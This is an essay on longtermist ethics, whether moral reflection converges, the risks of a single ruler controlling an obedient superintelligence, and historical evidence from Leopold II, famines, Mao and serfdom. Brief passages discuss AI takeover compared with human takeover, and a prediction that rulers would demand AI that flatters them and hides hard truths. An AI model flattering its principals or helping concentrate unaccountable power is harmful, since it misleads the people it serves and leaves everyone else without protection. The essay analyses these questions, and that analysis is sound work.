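If nearly all futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, near misses would be rare, and the only thing worth doing would be to make a near-best future more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested something like this with his rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

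*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the claim, which it calls Dichotomy, that futures fall into these two groups whatever we do. In one of its examples, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. Without the government, the expected value is 0.99 of what it might have been, and with it only 0.95, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government.

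Dichotomy would follow if every tolerable civilisation eventually drifted towards the same near-best state. The paper replies with an immortal dictator of the whole world. The value of that world could lie anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted, and cultural evolution could not correct a ruler who never had to compete. (Whether he would come to want the right things is a separate question about moral reflection.)

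The same conclusion would follow if value had a low upper limit, but this argument fails because value has no lower limit, so futures with different amounts of misery would be spread over an unlimited range below it. The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be far better than any other. The paper makes this precise as the claim that uses within 10% of the best are, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as the other uses that do some good. The comparison must include only likely uses, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but nobody will choose most of them.

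Even a ratio that large would not produce two clusters if different groups controlled different parts of space. Suppose those who want the best thing hold 30% of the resources, and everyone else produces things worth a thousandth as much. The future would score about 0.30. Increasing their share from 30% to 31% would raise the score by about 0.01, which is worth as much as a 0.01 increase from any other cause, though the change is far smaller than a drastic loss of potential. According to the paper, such a division could last because star systems may be easy to defend and AI systems could enforce an agreement indefinitely.

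If you give some credence to the view that value falls into two clusters and some to the view that it is spread evenly, your overall distribution still has substantial probability in the middle. If the clustered view deserves more weight because the best futures would be so much better if it were true, then a view on which the best is a hundred thousand times better than the rest deserves even more, and one with a ratio of ten billion more again, without end.

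This dispute matters a good deal. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the future would then be worth 10% of the best possible future. Removing all the risk would add 2 percentage points of value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72. The 10% is a personal estimate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he once put it below 1%, then raised it to nearly 10%, and later settled on 5% to 10%.

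### If value follows a power law

Value could change gradually from one possible future to the next, and nearly all of those futures could still be poor. This could happen if, among the things people like for their own sake and want to create more of, a few were many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest, and hardly anyone was especially keen on those few. Moral value would then follow a power law across human motivations, and a civilisation that gave people what they wanted would miss almost all of the possible value.

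The reasoning is that technology will offer far more options than nature does. At present, someone who wants to create happiness has to work with humans and other animals. A mature civilisation could use the same matter for a thousand minds like ours, a great many simpler ones or a single enormous one. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient source of anything valuable. But people are attached to human minds and earthly landscapes because of their own origins, so they would probably keep choosing them.

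This avoids the objection about arrangements of matter that nobody would choose, because it weights each option by how much people want it. Suppose, for example, that a thousand goals get equal shares of the resources, and that the $k$-th best produces $1/k^2$ as much value per unit as the best. The future is then worth 0.16% of what it would be if all the resources went to the best goal, and about three-fifths of that value comes from the group pursuing the best goal. If the goals instead ranged evenly from half as good as the best to equally good, the future would be worth 75%. A ruler who imposed one of the thousand goals in the first case at random would get the same 0.16% on average, but half the time he would get less than one part in 200,000.

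Nobody has measured the real distribution, and the argument needs more than a steep curve. If a tenth of all resources went to the best goal, the future would score at least 0.1 however steep the curve was. Trade between people with different goals might raise the score further. People may also want different things after more thought.

Those who think that morality depends on what people care about have a deeper reason to doubt that a near miss loses much value. A person who learned everything about two kinds of engineered bliss, invented long after her time and equally strange to her, might have no preference between them. If her values don't favor either one, she loses nothing by getting one instead of the other. But other people do seem to form views about very unfamiliar minds when they think about them, such as how much an insect's experience matters, and some end up far from where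 they started.

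## Whether reflection would lead a well-meaning ruler to the good

If reflection can greatly change people's opinions, it matters whether it would lead everyone to the same conclusions. A well-meaning ruler who reached different conclusions from everyone else could ruin the future.

### Distrusting everyone

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) uses "atheism" to mean a lack of faith in other minds. Yudkowsky has some faith in people but none in machines. Carlsmith asks what justifies the difference, since the extremal Goodhart argument for fearing slightly wrong values seems to apply to both.

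Some people already hold the values that Yudkowsky condemns in his thought experiments. Several of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life spent in an experience machine. If they still thought so after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standards they would be little better as rulers than a paperclip maximiser. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, often read the same blogs and reason in the same style as negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would rather have it empty. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions that disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each faction would see the others' ideal universe as a waste.

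The usual reasons for distrusting machines also seem to apply to people. Soares expects the first powerful AI to be a tangle of conflicting drives whose final aims depend on how it happens to resolve the conflicts, and Carlsmith thinks this describes humans fairly well. Yudkowsky has argued that failed predictions correct false beliefs but that there is no similar check on bad values, and this argument applies to people as well as machines.

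If tiny differences in values are fatal, people should fear what they themselves will want next year as well as what others want, and the only safe dictator is one's present self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion may slightly change someone's values, and not because they have learned anything.

Carlsmith does not hold this view, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He argues that certain assumptions tend to lead to it, and that anyone who wants to avoid it has to change or add to those assumptions. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would, both by not killing everyone and by making it a nice place to live.

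A powerful person might still do good if their selfish wants were fully satisfied, because they would then have no use for the remaining galaxies except to benefit other people. (Carlsmith asks whether engineers could then give machines wants that can be fully satisfied too.) In the LessWrong thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, where readers discussed his essay, one suggested that people's grand moral theories mostly rationalise instincts that they share. If so, a powerful person whose theory recommended something horrible would drop the theory. Shared instincts may rule out familiar horrors, but nobody has instincts about how to arrange a galaxy of digital minds.

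The most common reply to the worry that powerful people would create terrible futures is that humans would converge on the same values if they reflected. Carlsmith calls this a convenient and "thus-far-undefended" hypothesis. Readers in the thread disagreed about whether Yudkowsky holds it. Yudkowsky once wrote that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other people if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that cured him. This leaves open the case of psychopaths who would refuse the pill.

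### Whether people are already close to agreement

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse examine the hypothesis that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach the correct view of what makes a future good and be strongly moved to act on it. If so, even a global dictator would have a good chance of securing a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was valuable, come to want it and mostly get it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

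One reason to think reflection would lead a well-meaning ruler to the good is that people with very different outlooks already want much the same things, such as health, wealth and freedom. Many of their disagreements are about facts; two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any aim, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the agreement to end. People with different moral views might agree to cure the easy diseases, then to end extreme poverty, and then to do many other things, until they reach a choice where the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other.

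People also agree partly because those who disagree come under pressure. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that prohibited polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Nobody could put such pressure on a ruler with overwhelming power, so his moral views might move further from the norm than other people's do.

Hardly anyone has reflected for very long, either, so people whose views are close now may still move far apart with more reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest modelling reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. If their views were one unit apart after a year, they would be about ten units apart after a century and a thousand after a million years.

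This model assumes that nothing draws people back together, which is the point in dispute. If a view moves at random by about one unit a year along a line, after ten thousand years it will typically be about a hundred units from where it began. But if good arguments also move it a tenth of the way towards a particular conclusion each year, it will typically end up within two or three units of that conclusion and stay near it, wherever it started. Even a weak influence can make views converge, as long as it pulls everyone towards the same conclusion.

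Moral progress is uncertain evidence of such an influence. Over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people brought up with modern values will naturally think history has been heading in the right direction. The change may also have had causes unrelated to moral insight. Perhaps liberal societies did better economically while human labour was valuable, in which case the trend could end once machines do the work. It is also unclear whether values are still converging. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, but have not vetted, research by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev which found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over forty years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

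Much of the progress also came about because the victims demanded it, by arguing, protesting, striking and building movements. Chickens can do none of this, although people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Nor can people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. People who were not victims have also helped bring about progress. Many who campaigned against slavery had never suffered it, and some people now campaign for chickens. But these campaigners needed a public that could force a change, and a ruler with overwhelming power could ignore them all.

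### What better advice and more wealth could do

A ruler with a superintelligence would have far better help than any past moralist had. Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely able to do philosophy at all. An AI could settle disputes of fact, point out mistakes that people would recognise at once, and simulate a person thinking for millions of years from many starting points. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would help, but two people can reason without error from different starting points and still reach different conclusions.

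People may also not want to know what they would conclude after reflection, or to act on it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after enough reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they would probably still buy the present. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought also might not convince them today. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

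Wealth might make a ruler generous even if argument didn't. People's wants for themselves tend to have diminishing returns, while their wish to help others may not. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is

$$1000\ln x + y$$

where $x$ is what he spends on himself and $y$ is what he spends on others. He spends the first thousand units on himself, because each of them is worth more to him that way, and he gives away the rest. If he has a thousand units he gives nothing, and if he has a million he gives 99.9%. So even a weak wish to do good could end up directing nearly all the resources of a very rich person.

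The result is quite different if he also wants something for himself without limit. If each unit spent on monuments to himself is worth 1.1 to him, however many he already has, other people get nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse give shrines, galaxies owned as collector's items and endless copies of oneself as possible examples. They also estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn but may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. Their giving is weak evidence about a ruler, who would be vastly richer and have no rivals to outdo.

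How much people would converge also depends on what morality is. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Such facts could be the common influence that the random walk leaves out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that convergence is more likely if realism is true. But the moral truth might be very strange, because it need not suit human tastes. People might learn it and remain unmoved, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs always motivate people, those who suspect they would dislike the truth might avoid learning it.

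The main alternative they consider is that what is good, relative to each person, depends on what that person would want after reflection. This brings morality much closer to people's wishes but gives different people less reason to agree. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality, so people who all aim to maximize "pleasure" could be pursuing different things. People could also reflect in different ways, with some giving more weight to their first intuitions and others to simple principles.

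MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone could agree to produce whatever states minds find most attractive, because people already value experiences that don't attract them in this simple way, such as sad films and exhausting exercise.

Many people who fear AI but would trust a human ruler assume that humans would converge with each other and machines would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than either no convergence or very broad convergence. They think shared human tastes are too vague to bring everyone to the same tiny target, and that any feature of the world strong enough to do so would probably bring other minds there too. This reasoning depends on the target being tiny. If an easygoing view is correct, rough agreement would be enough, and a common human nature might well provide it.

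MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that widespread convergence is unlikely, and they put more hope in a minority who converge and then bargain with everyone else. Arguments like these led MacAskill to estimate that, if humanity survives, the future will be between 5% and 10% as valuable as the best feasible one, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

### Two ways of wanting to do good

The convergence MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind requires a particular motive, which they illustrate with Bob, who asks to speak to the manager. If Bob asks because the manager is his friend, he will lose interest on hearing that someone else now has the job. If he has a complaint, he wants to speak to whoever is the manager, and he will find out who that is if he has to.

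Wanting to do good can take two forms. Imagine someone who fights poverty and believes this is the best thing to do. If they would carry on after learning that something else was better, they want the good *de re* (roughly, "of the thing itself"). If they would switch, they want it *de dicto* ("of what is said"), meaning that they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be.

Both people are sincere, and in ordinary life it may be impossible to tell them apart. The difference shows when they have made a mistake. Suppose two rulers are filling the galaxy with human settlements because they believe human lives are the best thing there could be. Their advisers then show them that another kind of mind would live far better on the same resources. The ruler who simply wants there to be people builds the settlements anyway, while the ruler who wants whatever is best changes the plan.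 The second ruler would probably have ordered a search for such mistakes before anyone suggested it.

If mostly-great futures are a narrow target, people are very unlikely to hit it unless some of them aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think that some people may need to want the good *de dicto*, which means wanting whatever is good, even if it turns out to differ from what they now value. They see little of this motive today. They say that most people like a number of things, including their own power, and want more of them.

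Many philosophers find the motive unattractive. Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends, and that caring about these only because it is right is a kind of fetish. According to Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, Kant's view that an action deserves praise only if it comes from a sense of duty has recently given way to the view that it deserves praise when it responds to the features that make it right. The charge of fetishism has always had opponents. *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997) argues that caring about what is right as such is not a fetish, and that caring about the particular thing is not always morally better. Bosco (2025) challenges the charge again in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*.

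That dispute is largely about which motive makes a person admirable, but a ruler's subjects have more urgent concerns. A ruler who wants whatever is best can admit a mistake and change course, which is a great advantage for them. But he is also dangerous, because if a clever argument persuaded him that people should make way for some superior kind of mind, he would have no reason to hesitate, whereas a ruler who loved people would refuse. Subjects might reasonably hope for a ruler with both motives, who looks hard for his own errors but will not give up everything he loves because of one argument.

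### One kind ruler with an obedient AI

Suppose Marta, a kind and honest doctor, comes to control an obedient superintelligence that nobody can resist. She wants what is best for everyone and nothing for herself. Well-meaning rulers have caused disasters before, often through ignorance or haste, but Marta has a better adviser than any of them had and as much time as she likes.

The ruler begins by telling the AI to give everyone a good life. The AI has to infer the details from her intentions, but she has never thought about most of them. She has no view on how many people there should be, or on whether a life of blissful illusion is a good one. The AI can ask her, but her answers may depend on the order and wording of its questions. Otherwise it has to guess, and it will apply each guess to everyone.

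An optimist can reply that a superintelligence would handle vague instructions much better than any human servant. It could show Marta in detail where each choice would lead. It could start with disease and hunger, where her exact meaning hardly matters, and leave harder questions for later. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, worries that human rulers would make extremely damaging mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid, but he grants that a ruler who followed AI advice could do as well as the AI.

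Good advice would prevent misunderstandings, but the AI can't learn what Marta intends if she hasn't formed an intention. The AI could predict what she would decide after centuries of thought, but it would first have to choose among many ways for her to think, which might lead to different decisions. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, concluded that people can't forever aim to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often now. When Marta does this, she also chooses for everyone else.

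A religious community refuses Marta's offer of the treatment that stops ageing, and she thinks its members are throwing their lives away. She would never force them to accept it, but she may not need to, because her AI could probably talk them into it. They might end up grateful, and she might take their gratitude as proof that she had been right.

A kind ruler, however, would care about what the dissenters want as well as what she wants for them. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one reader called this the main case for optimism about extremely powerful humans. Two people need not have similar values if each wants the other to get what they want. Marta may find it baffling that anyone would refuse to live for a thousand years and still want them to be free to refuse. The more power she has, the better she can protect that freedom, and with so many stars available she would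 give up almost nothing by doing so. Davidson adds that people often behave badly because they gain something from it, and a ruler who already has security and abundance has less to gain from mistreating anyone.

The reader who made this argument conceded that some people might lose the wish on reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more doubtful, because after long enough Marta and her subjects may be extraordinarily different from who they are now. Counting on their bond to last is like a six-year-old being certain that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

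Even if Marta's wish to give people what they want lasted, some of their wants would conflict. Another reader in the same thread pointed out that in a world where everyone wants tasty food and nobody minds if others starve, people could still all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. But the parents in the religious community want their children to live by its rules, and some of the children want the treatment, so Marta can't satisfy both. People with comparable power might strike a bargain, but here Marta decides, and the losers have nobody to appeal to.

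Her concern for what others want also covers only those she counts as others. Suppose she believes that digital minds feel nothing, and has the AI run trillions of them to do the work that keeps everyone comfortable. They never protest, because the AI designed them only to work. If she is wrong, she may have caused more suffering than all the tyrants in history while trying to be kind to people.

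If Marta wants whatever is best, she will guard against this by regularly telling the AI to look for victims she has overlooked. She could also have it give the digital minds pleasant lives just in case. Many slave owners did not want to find out whether slavery was wrong, so a ruler who wants to know would be a great improvement. But she will ask only if she suspects that she might be mistaken, and an obedient AI need not raise the matter itself. It might also be unable to prove to her which minds are conscious. And there isn't always a safe choice, since creating trillions more people could be a great good on one moral view and a grave mistake on another.

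As long as Marta can change her mind, she can correct many of these errors, though not for those who have already suffered from them. The most dangerous decisions are those she can't reverse. She might send machines to settle distant galaxies under rules that nobody can alter, or redesign human nature so that later generations never miss what she removed.

The ruler could put such decisions off. The stars will last for billions of years, and without rivals she has no need to hurry. She could spend ten thousand years thinking, avoid actions she can't undo, and have the AI warn her before anything becomes permanent. This is probably an absolute ruler's wisest option, but people who fear that a rival will act first may not be able to take it.

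But Marta would remain in charge while she waited, and ten thousand years of books, friendships and flattery would change her. Some of those changes would bring her no closer to the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some ideas may spread so easily, and discourage further change so strongly, that people who adopt them never give them up. Among equals, somebody else might notice this happening. One reader in the LessWrong thread distrusted even their present self with unlimited power, and knew of no safe way to reflect except together with many others of about the same power. Marta would have no equals, and although she could order her AI to contradict her, it would stop whenever she told it to.

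A well-meaning ruler could create equals by irreversibly giving away some of her power. She would have a good reason to do this if she doubted her own judgement, but might see none if she trusted it. Another reader was willing to bet that, with perfect knowledge, we would find that some people could have been trusted with absolute power, and that nobody could have identified them in advance.

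## What the history of rulers shows

No one can test what a person would do with control of the world, so people who argue about rulers like Marta use past rulers as evidence. In 2026 two contributors to LessWrong, Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it, did this in a debate about powerful AI that obeys one person or a few. They had already disagreed in comment threads. Each wrote a statement in private, sent it to the other, and revised it to better withstand the other's arguments. After about ten rounds over about a month, they agreed to stop revising and published the statements, still in disagreement.

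cousin_it expects the people in control to treat everyone else badly, and thinks that many AIs owned by many people would give a much better chance of a good future. Herd expects a single ruler with a loyal superintelligence to produce good or very good results, with a probability of 90% to 99%. He puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10%. He is more afraid of spreading such AI widely, because someone might use it to seize power or build terrible weapons, and he believes that secure power tends to improve people. Neither of them likes either option. Both would rather that nobody built superintelligence, or that it had good values of its own instead of obeying someone.

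According to cousin_it, subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler's power was more absolute and less accountable, and the size of the gap in power explains most of the abuse. Herd instead thinks that rulers mostly did harm because they wanted labour, wealth or safety, or because they didn't know what they were doing. On this view, a ruler served by a superintelligence would have none of these reasons to do harm.

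### Leopold's two countries

cousin_it's main example is Leopold II, who was King of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats his career as a natural experiment, since the ruler's character and upbringing were the same in both places. In Belgium, Leopold supported public works to relieve unemployment and a law that kept children under twelve out of work. In the Congo, which he never visited, his agents set quotas for wild rubber. His police force earned commissions on what it collected, and it flogged, mutilated and killed people who fell short.

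Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast by the number of supporters Leopold needed. Leopold depended on an elected parliament in Belgium, but on a few armed men in the Congo. A ruler's winning coalition is the group whose support he must have to stay in power. Suppose a ruler has a million coins to spend. If his coalition has a hundred members, he can give each of them ten thousand. If it has half a million, each would get only two coins, and he would do better to build a sewer worth five coins to everybody.

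To check that racism was not the real cause, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory for 32 years from 1965. Mobutu was Congolese, relied on a similarly small coalition and stole on a huge scale, and incomes in Zaire (as he renamed the country) stayed well below the African average. This check is weaker than it looks because Mobutu took over a country that Leopold had damaged. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) found that people inside the old rubber concessions are still less educated, less healthy and poorer. Their chiefs provide fewer public goods and are more likely to have inherited the post, but the people are more trusting and more willing to share.

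The Belgian half of the experiment has problems too. Bueno de Mesquita credits Leopold with strengthening the growth of Belgian fuel consumption, but in the equation he prints, consumption grew about half as fast during the reign as in other years. Belgian workers also pressed for change themselves. Riots and strikes preceded the reforms of the late 1880s, and a general strike in 1893 pushed parliament into giving every adult man a vote. This supports cousin_it's argument, because it suggests that Belgians did better partly because they could make trouble.

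Historians also doubt that one man's unlimited power explains the violence. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) attributes it partly to a state that was short of money and too weak to supervise its agents. Left to improvise, the agents copied methods from the slave traders of the eastern Congo. Concession companies took the system to the neighbouring French Congo. France was a republic, but the Africans who gathered the rubber could not vote its government out.

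So the gap in power between rulers and victims seems to matter more than whether the ruler is a king, but it can't be the whole explanation. Roes points out that the forced cotton growing of a later period was just as coercive but didn't produce the same culture of violence. The gap in power was still enormous, but other things had changed, including the world price of rubber, the bonuses for collecting it and the desperation of a nearly bankrupt state.

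Herd can fairly say that this supports him, since a ruler with robots would not need people to gather rubber. Leopold's use of the money is harder for Herd to explain. By the turn of the century, the Free State had gone from deficits to large surpluses, so Leopold could have eased the quotas or paid for proper administration. According to Roes, he instead kept the administration short of funds and reserved large sums for his imperial projects and his own glorification. He still wanted more even though he was already one of the richest men in Europe.

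Estimates of the deaths in Leopold's Congo range from about 3 million to more than 20 million. Nobody took a reliable census beforehand, and deaths from the killing are hard to separate from the effects of epidemics, hunger and falling birth rates. *The Crime of the Congo* (Kiernan, 2023) describes a continuing dispute about whether to call it genocide. Much of the dispute is about intent. Leopold wanted rubber, and as far as anyone can tell he was indifferent to the deaths, as a paperclip maximiser would be.

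### Needing people's work and needing their consent

cousin_it grants that an AI-assisted ruler would be under no economic pressure to exploit anyone, and turns to a people whose labour was not needed. The early United States had little use for Native American workers, and it drove them out. Herd answers that the settlers wanted their land.

Herd is mostly right about the motive. The US government removed the Cherokee from Georgia in the 1830s to make room for farmers and gold miners, and thousands died on the way. But the claim about labour is too simple, because being useful to settlers did not save Native people. English colonists in Carolina enslaved tens of thousands of them, and a Californian law of 1850 let settlers force them to work. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1870.

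Some of the disagreement comes from using "need" in two senses. A ruler who needs people's support has a reason to treat them well, but one who needs only their work and can take it by force has a reason to treat them badly.

| People | Did the ruler need their support? | Did he want their labour? | Did he want their land or resources? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgians under Leopold | Yes | Yes | No | Gradual reform |
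| Congolese under Leopold | No | Yes | Yes | Forced labour, mass death |
| Native Americans in the expanding US | No | Sometimes | Yes | Expulsion, killing |
| Zairians under Mobutu | Only a few | Little | Yes | Poverty, repression |
| Subjects of a ruler with an obedient superintelligence | No | No | Perhaps | Unknown |

Superintelligence would remove both the main protection against harm and the main motive for it. cousin_it emphasises the loss of the protection, while Herd emphasises the loss of the motive. There are hardly any historical cases in which both disappeared.

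States that live on oil or minerals come closest, because their rulers can get rich without much work from most of the population. Mobutu had copper and foreign aid, and did little for his people. In Equatorial Guinea, the same president has ruled since 1979, and most people stayed poor after oil made the state rich. But Kuwait and Qatar have made their citizens some of the wealthiest people in the world, which is decent evidence for Herd's claim that rulers share when it costs them little. Their rulers also have reasons to buy loyalty, though. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia quickly promised its people benefits worth about $130 billion. The migrant workers who do much of the labour in the Gulf, and who can be sent home if they complain, have done far worse than the citizens.

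Bueno de Mesquita's theory allows for a generous autocrat. A ruler with a small coalition has money left over after paying his supporters, and he can spend it on the public if he likes. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Deng Xiaoping in China as rulers who did. He thinks most autocrats don't want to help the public, and that most of those who do, including Mao Zedong, have bad ideas about how to do it. A superintelligence could give autocrats better ideas, but it wouldn't necessarily make them want to help.

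Powerful people have occasionally paid a lot to stop a wrong that profited them. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape calculated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. That is hard to explain if rulers respond only to need. But the campaign followed decades of petitions and boycotts, and the politicians who voted for it had to worry about religious voters.

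In the discussion after the debate, cousin_it argued that history puts an upper limit on how good people are by nature, since rich countries could easily prevent much of their homelessness and don't. Herd replied that even a small share of a hugely expanded economy would leave people better off than they have ever been. This is probably true if the ruler gives away any fixed share, but the historical examples were supposed to tell us whether he would.

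### Famine before and after independence

cousin_it's evidence that spreading power helps is India, where famines regularly killed millions under British rule and, he says, stopped instantly with independence and never returned. The economist Amartya Sen has made the best-known argument of this kind. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the five previous years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Some 3 million people died, on his estimate, largely because wartime inflation had put rice beyond the reach of labourers. He later claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because governments that face elections and a free press can't afford to let one happen.

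Peter Bowbrick and Mark Tauger have disputed Bengal's food figures, arguing that the harvest was much worse than Sen believed and that crop disease was an important cause. The timing is a bigger problem for cousin_it's argument. India's great peacetime famines had largely ended by about 1910, almost four decades before independence. Railways had a lot to do with this. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that in Indian districts between 1875 and 1919, failed rains did much less damage once a railway had arrived. The 1943 famine came during a war, after the authorities had removed rice and boats from coastal Bengal to keep them from the Japanese, and London was slow to spare ships for grain.

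Hunger continued in India after independence in 1947. In 1966 and 1967, drought ruined harvests in the state of Bihar. Ministers avoided the word "famine" before an election, and the new state government declared one afterward. Large American grain shipments and public relief kept the official count of starvation deaths to a few thousand. Maharashtra had three years of severe drought in the early 1970s and gave relief work to millions of people. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna still found evidence of excess deaths there, perhaps 100,000 or more. These were serious failures, but they killed far fewer people than the colonial famines.

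Sen's general rule is less secure than the Indian case. Bangladesh held a parliamentary election in 1973 and had a famine in 1974 that killed hundreds of thousands by unofficial estimates. Olivier Rubin has used the cases of Bihar, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 to argue that elected politicians may neglect the hungry, quarrel over blame or hide a crisis. Defenders can reply that some of these were poor examples of a functioning democracy, but if they say this whenever a democracy has a famine, the rule no longer predicts anything.

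Sen himself pointed out that elections had failed to prevent many deaths in India. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths matched the toll of China's great famine every eight years or so. Voters punished politicians much more for famine than for chronic malnutrition.

Even so, the comparison with China supports most of cousin_it's argument. China in 1958 had no foreign rulers, and its leaders claimed to govern for the peasants, but it then had the worst famine ever recorded. The country had no opposition parties, no free newspapers and no way to vote the government out.

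### Rulers who did not know

Herd uses the same famine to argue that incompetence kills more people than cruelty, perhaps ten times as many or more. His example is Mao's 1958 campaign to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also eat insects, and pests multiplied when the birds were gone. The economist Eyal Frank and colleagues compared Chinese counties that had been good habitat for sparrows with counties that had not, and concluded that killing the birds accounted for nearly a fifth of the crop losses in the famine.

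The campaign against the sparrows was not malicious, but scientists had warned the government what might happen. Most of the famine had other causes. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the countryside had enough food to prevent mass starvation if it had been shared evenly. More people died in the regions that produced more food per head, because the state set its grain quotas by expected harvests and did not adjust them when harvests were bad. They put the number of deaths between 16.5 million and 45 million.

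Mao also got better information than Herd's account implies. At a party meeting at Lushan in the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told him that the policy was going badly. Mao had him dismissed and began a campaign against officials who agreed with him. Local cadres learned to report good harvests and to beat peasants for hiding grain that did not exist. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates that at least 2.5 million of the dead were beaten or tortured to death. Mao eventually retreated, and the authorities took sparrows off the list of pests in 1960, which is some evidence that facts could reach him, though very late.

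A truthful superintelligence would help a ruler who lacked information much more than a ruler who punished people for providing it. cousin_it predicts that rulers will insist on AI that flatters them and never second-guesses them. Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask a superintelligence to soften the truth and would remember asking, which would make it harder to fool himself this way than through ordinary self-deception. But Mao presumably remembered dismissing Peng, which suggests that such a memory may not stop a ruler from fooling himself.

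Herd makes a stronger case with Ryazan. In 1959 the party chief of this Russian region, Aleksei Larionov, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat deliveries in a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying cattle from neighbouring regions. He became a Hero of Socialist Labour, but production collapsed the next year and he killed himself. Khrushchev had encouraged the lie by promising that the Soviet Union would soon overtake America in meat, but he did want the meat, and nobody gained from the result. An honest adviser with an accurate count of the cattle would have prevented the disaster.

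His remaining case is late Russian serfdom, which he says he learned about by asking two AI models. He thinks nobles exploited their serfs for income and seldom for pleasure. Historians would mostly agree about the income. Steven Hoch's study of one large estate, Petrovskoe, found that managers flogged about four-fifths of the adult working men within two years in the late 1820s, chiefly to keep the work going. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition all rose after emancipation in 1861. Serfdom was wasteful as well as cruel, although nobles who lost their serfs could still be worse off.

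It is harder to know whether sadism was rare. In 1768 a court found the noblewoman Darya Saltykova responsible for the deaths of 38 serfs. Officials had ignored complaints about her for years, and in 1767 Catherine the Great had forbidden serfs to petition against their owners. Under such rules, most cruelty would leave no record. Sexual exploitation, which Herd accepts was probably common, also does not fit well with the idea that rulers hurt people only for labour or money. A superintelligence could offer a ruler any imaginable substitute for a victim, but a ruler who wants power over a real person might not accept one.

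### Leaders who died by chance

Famous tyrants are a biased sample, because historians write more about Mao than about forgettable autocrats who did little harm. In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this bias by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. They compared each country's economic growth in the years before and after the death. Unlike changes of leader through elections or coups, these deaths seldom happen because the economy is doing badly. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times.

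Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed significantly more when a leader died in office from natural causes or an accident than it did at other times. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about 35% richer after twenty years than it would otherwise be. The effect was strong in autocracies, but they could not detect one in democracies.

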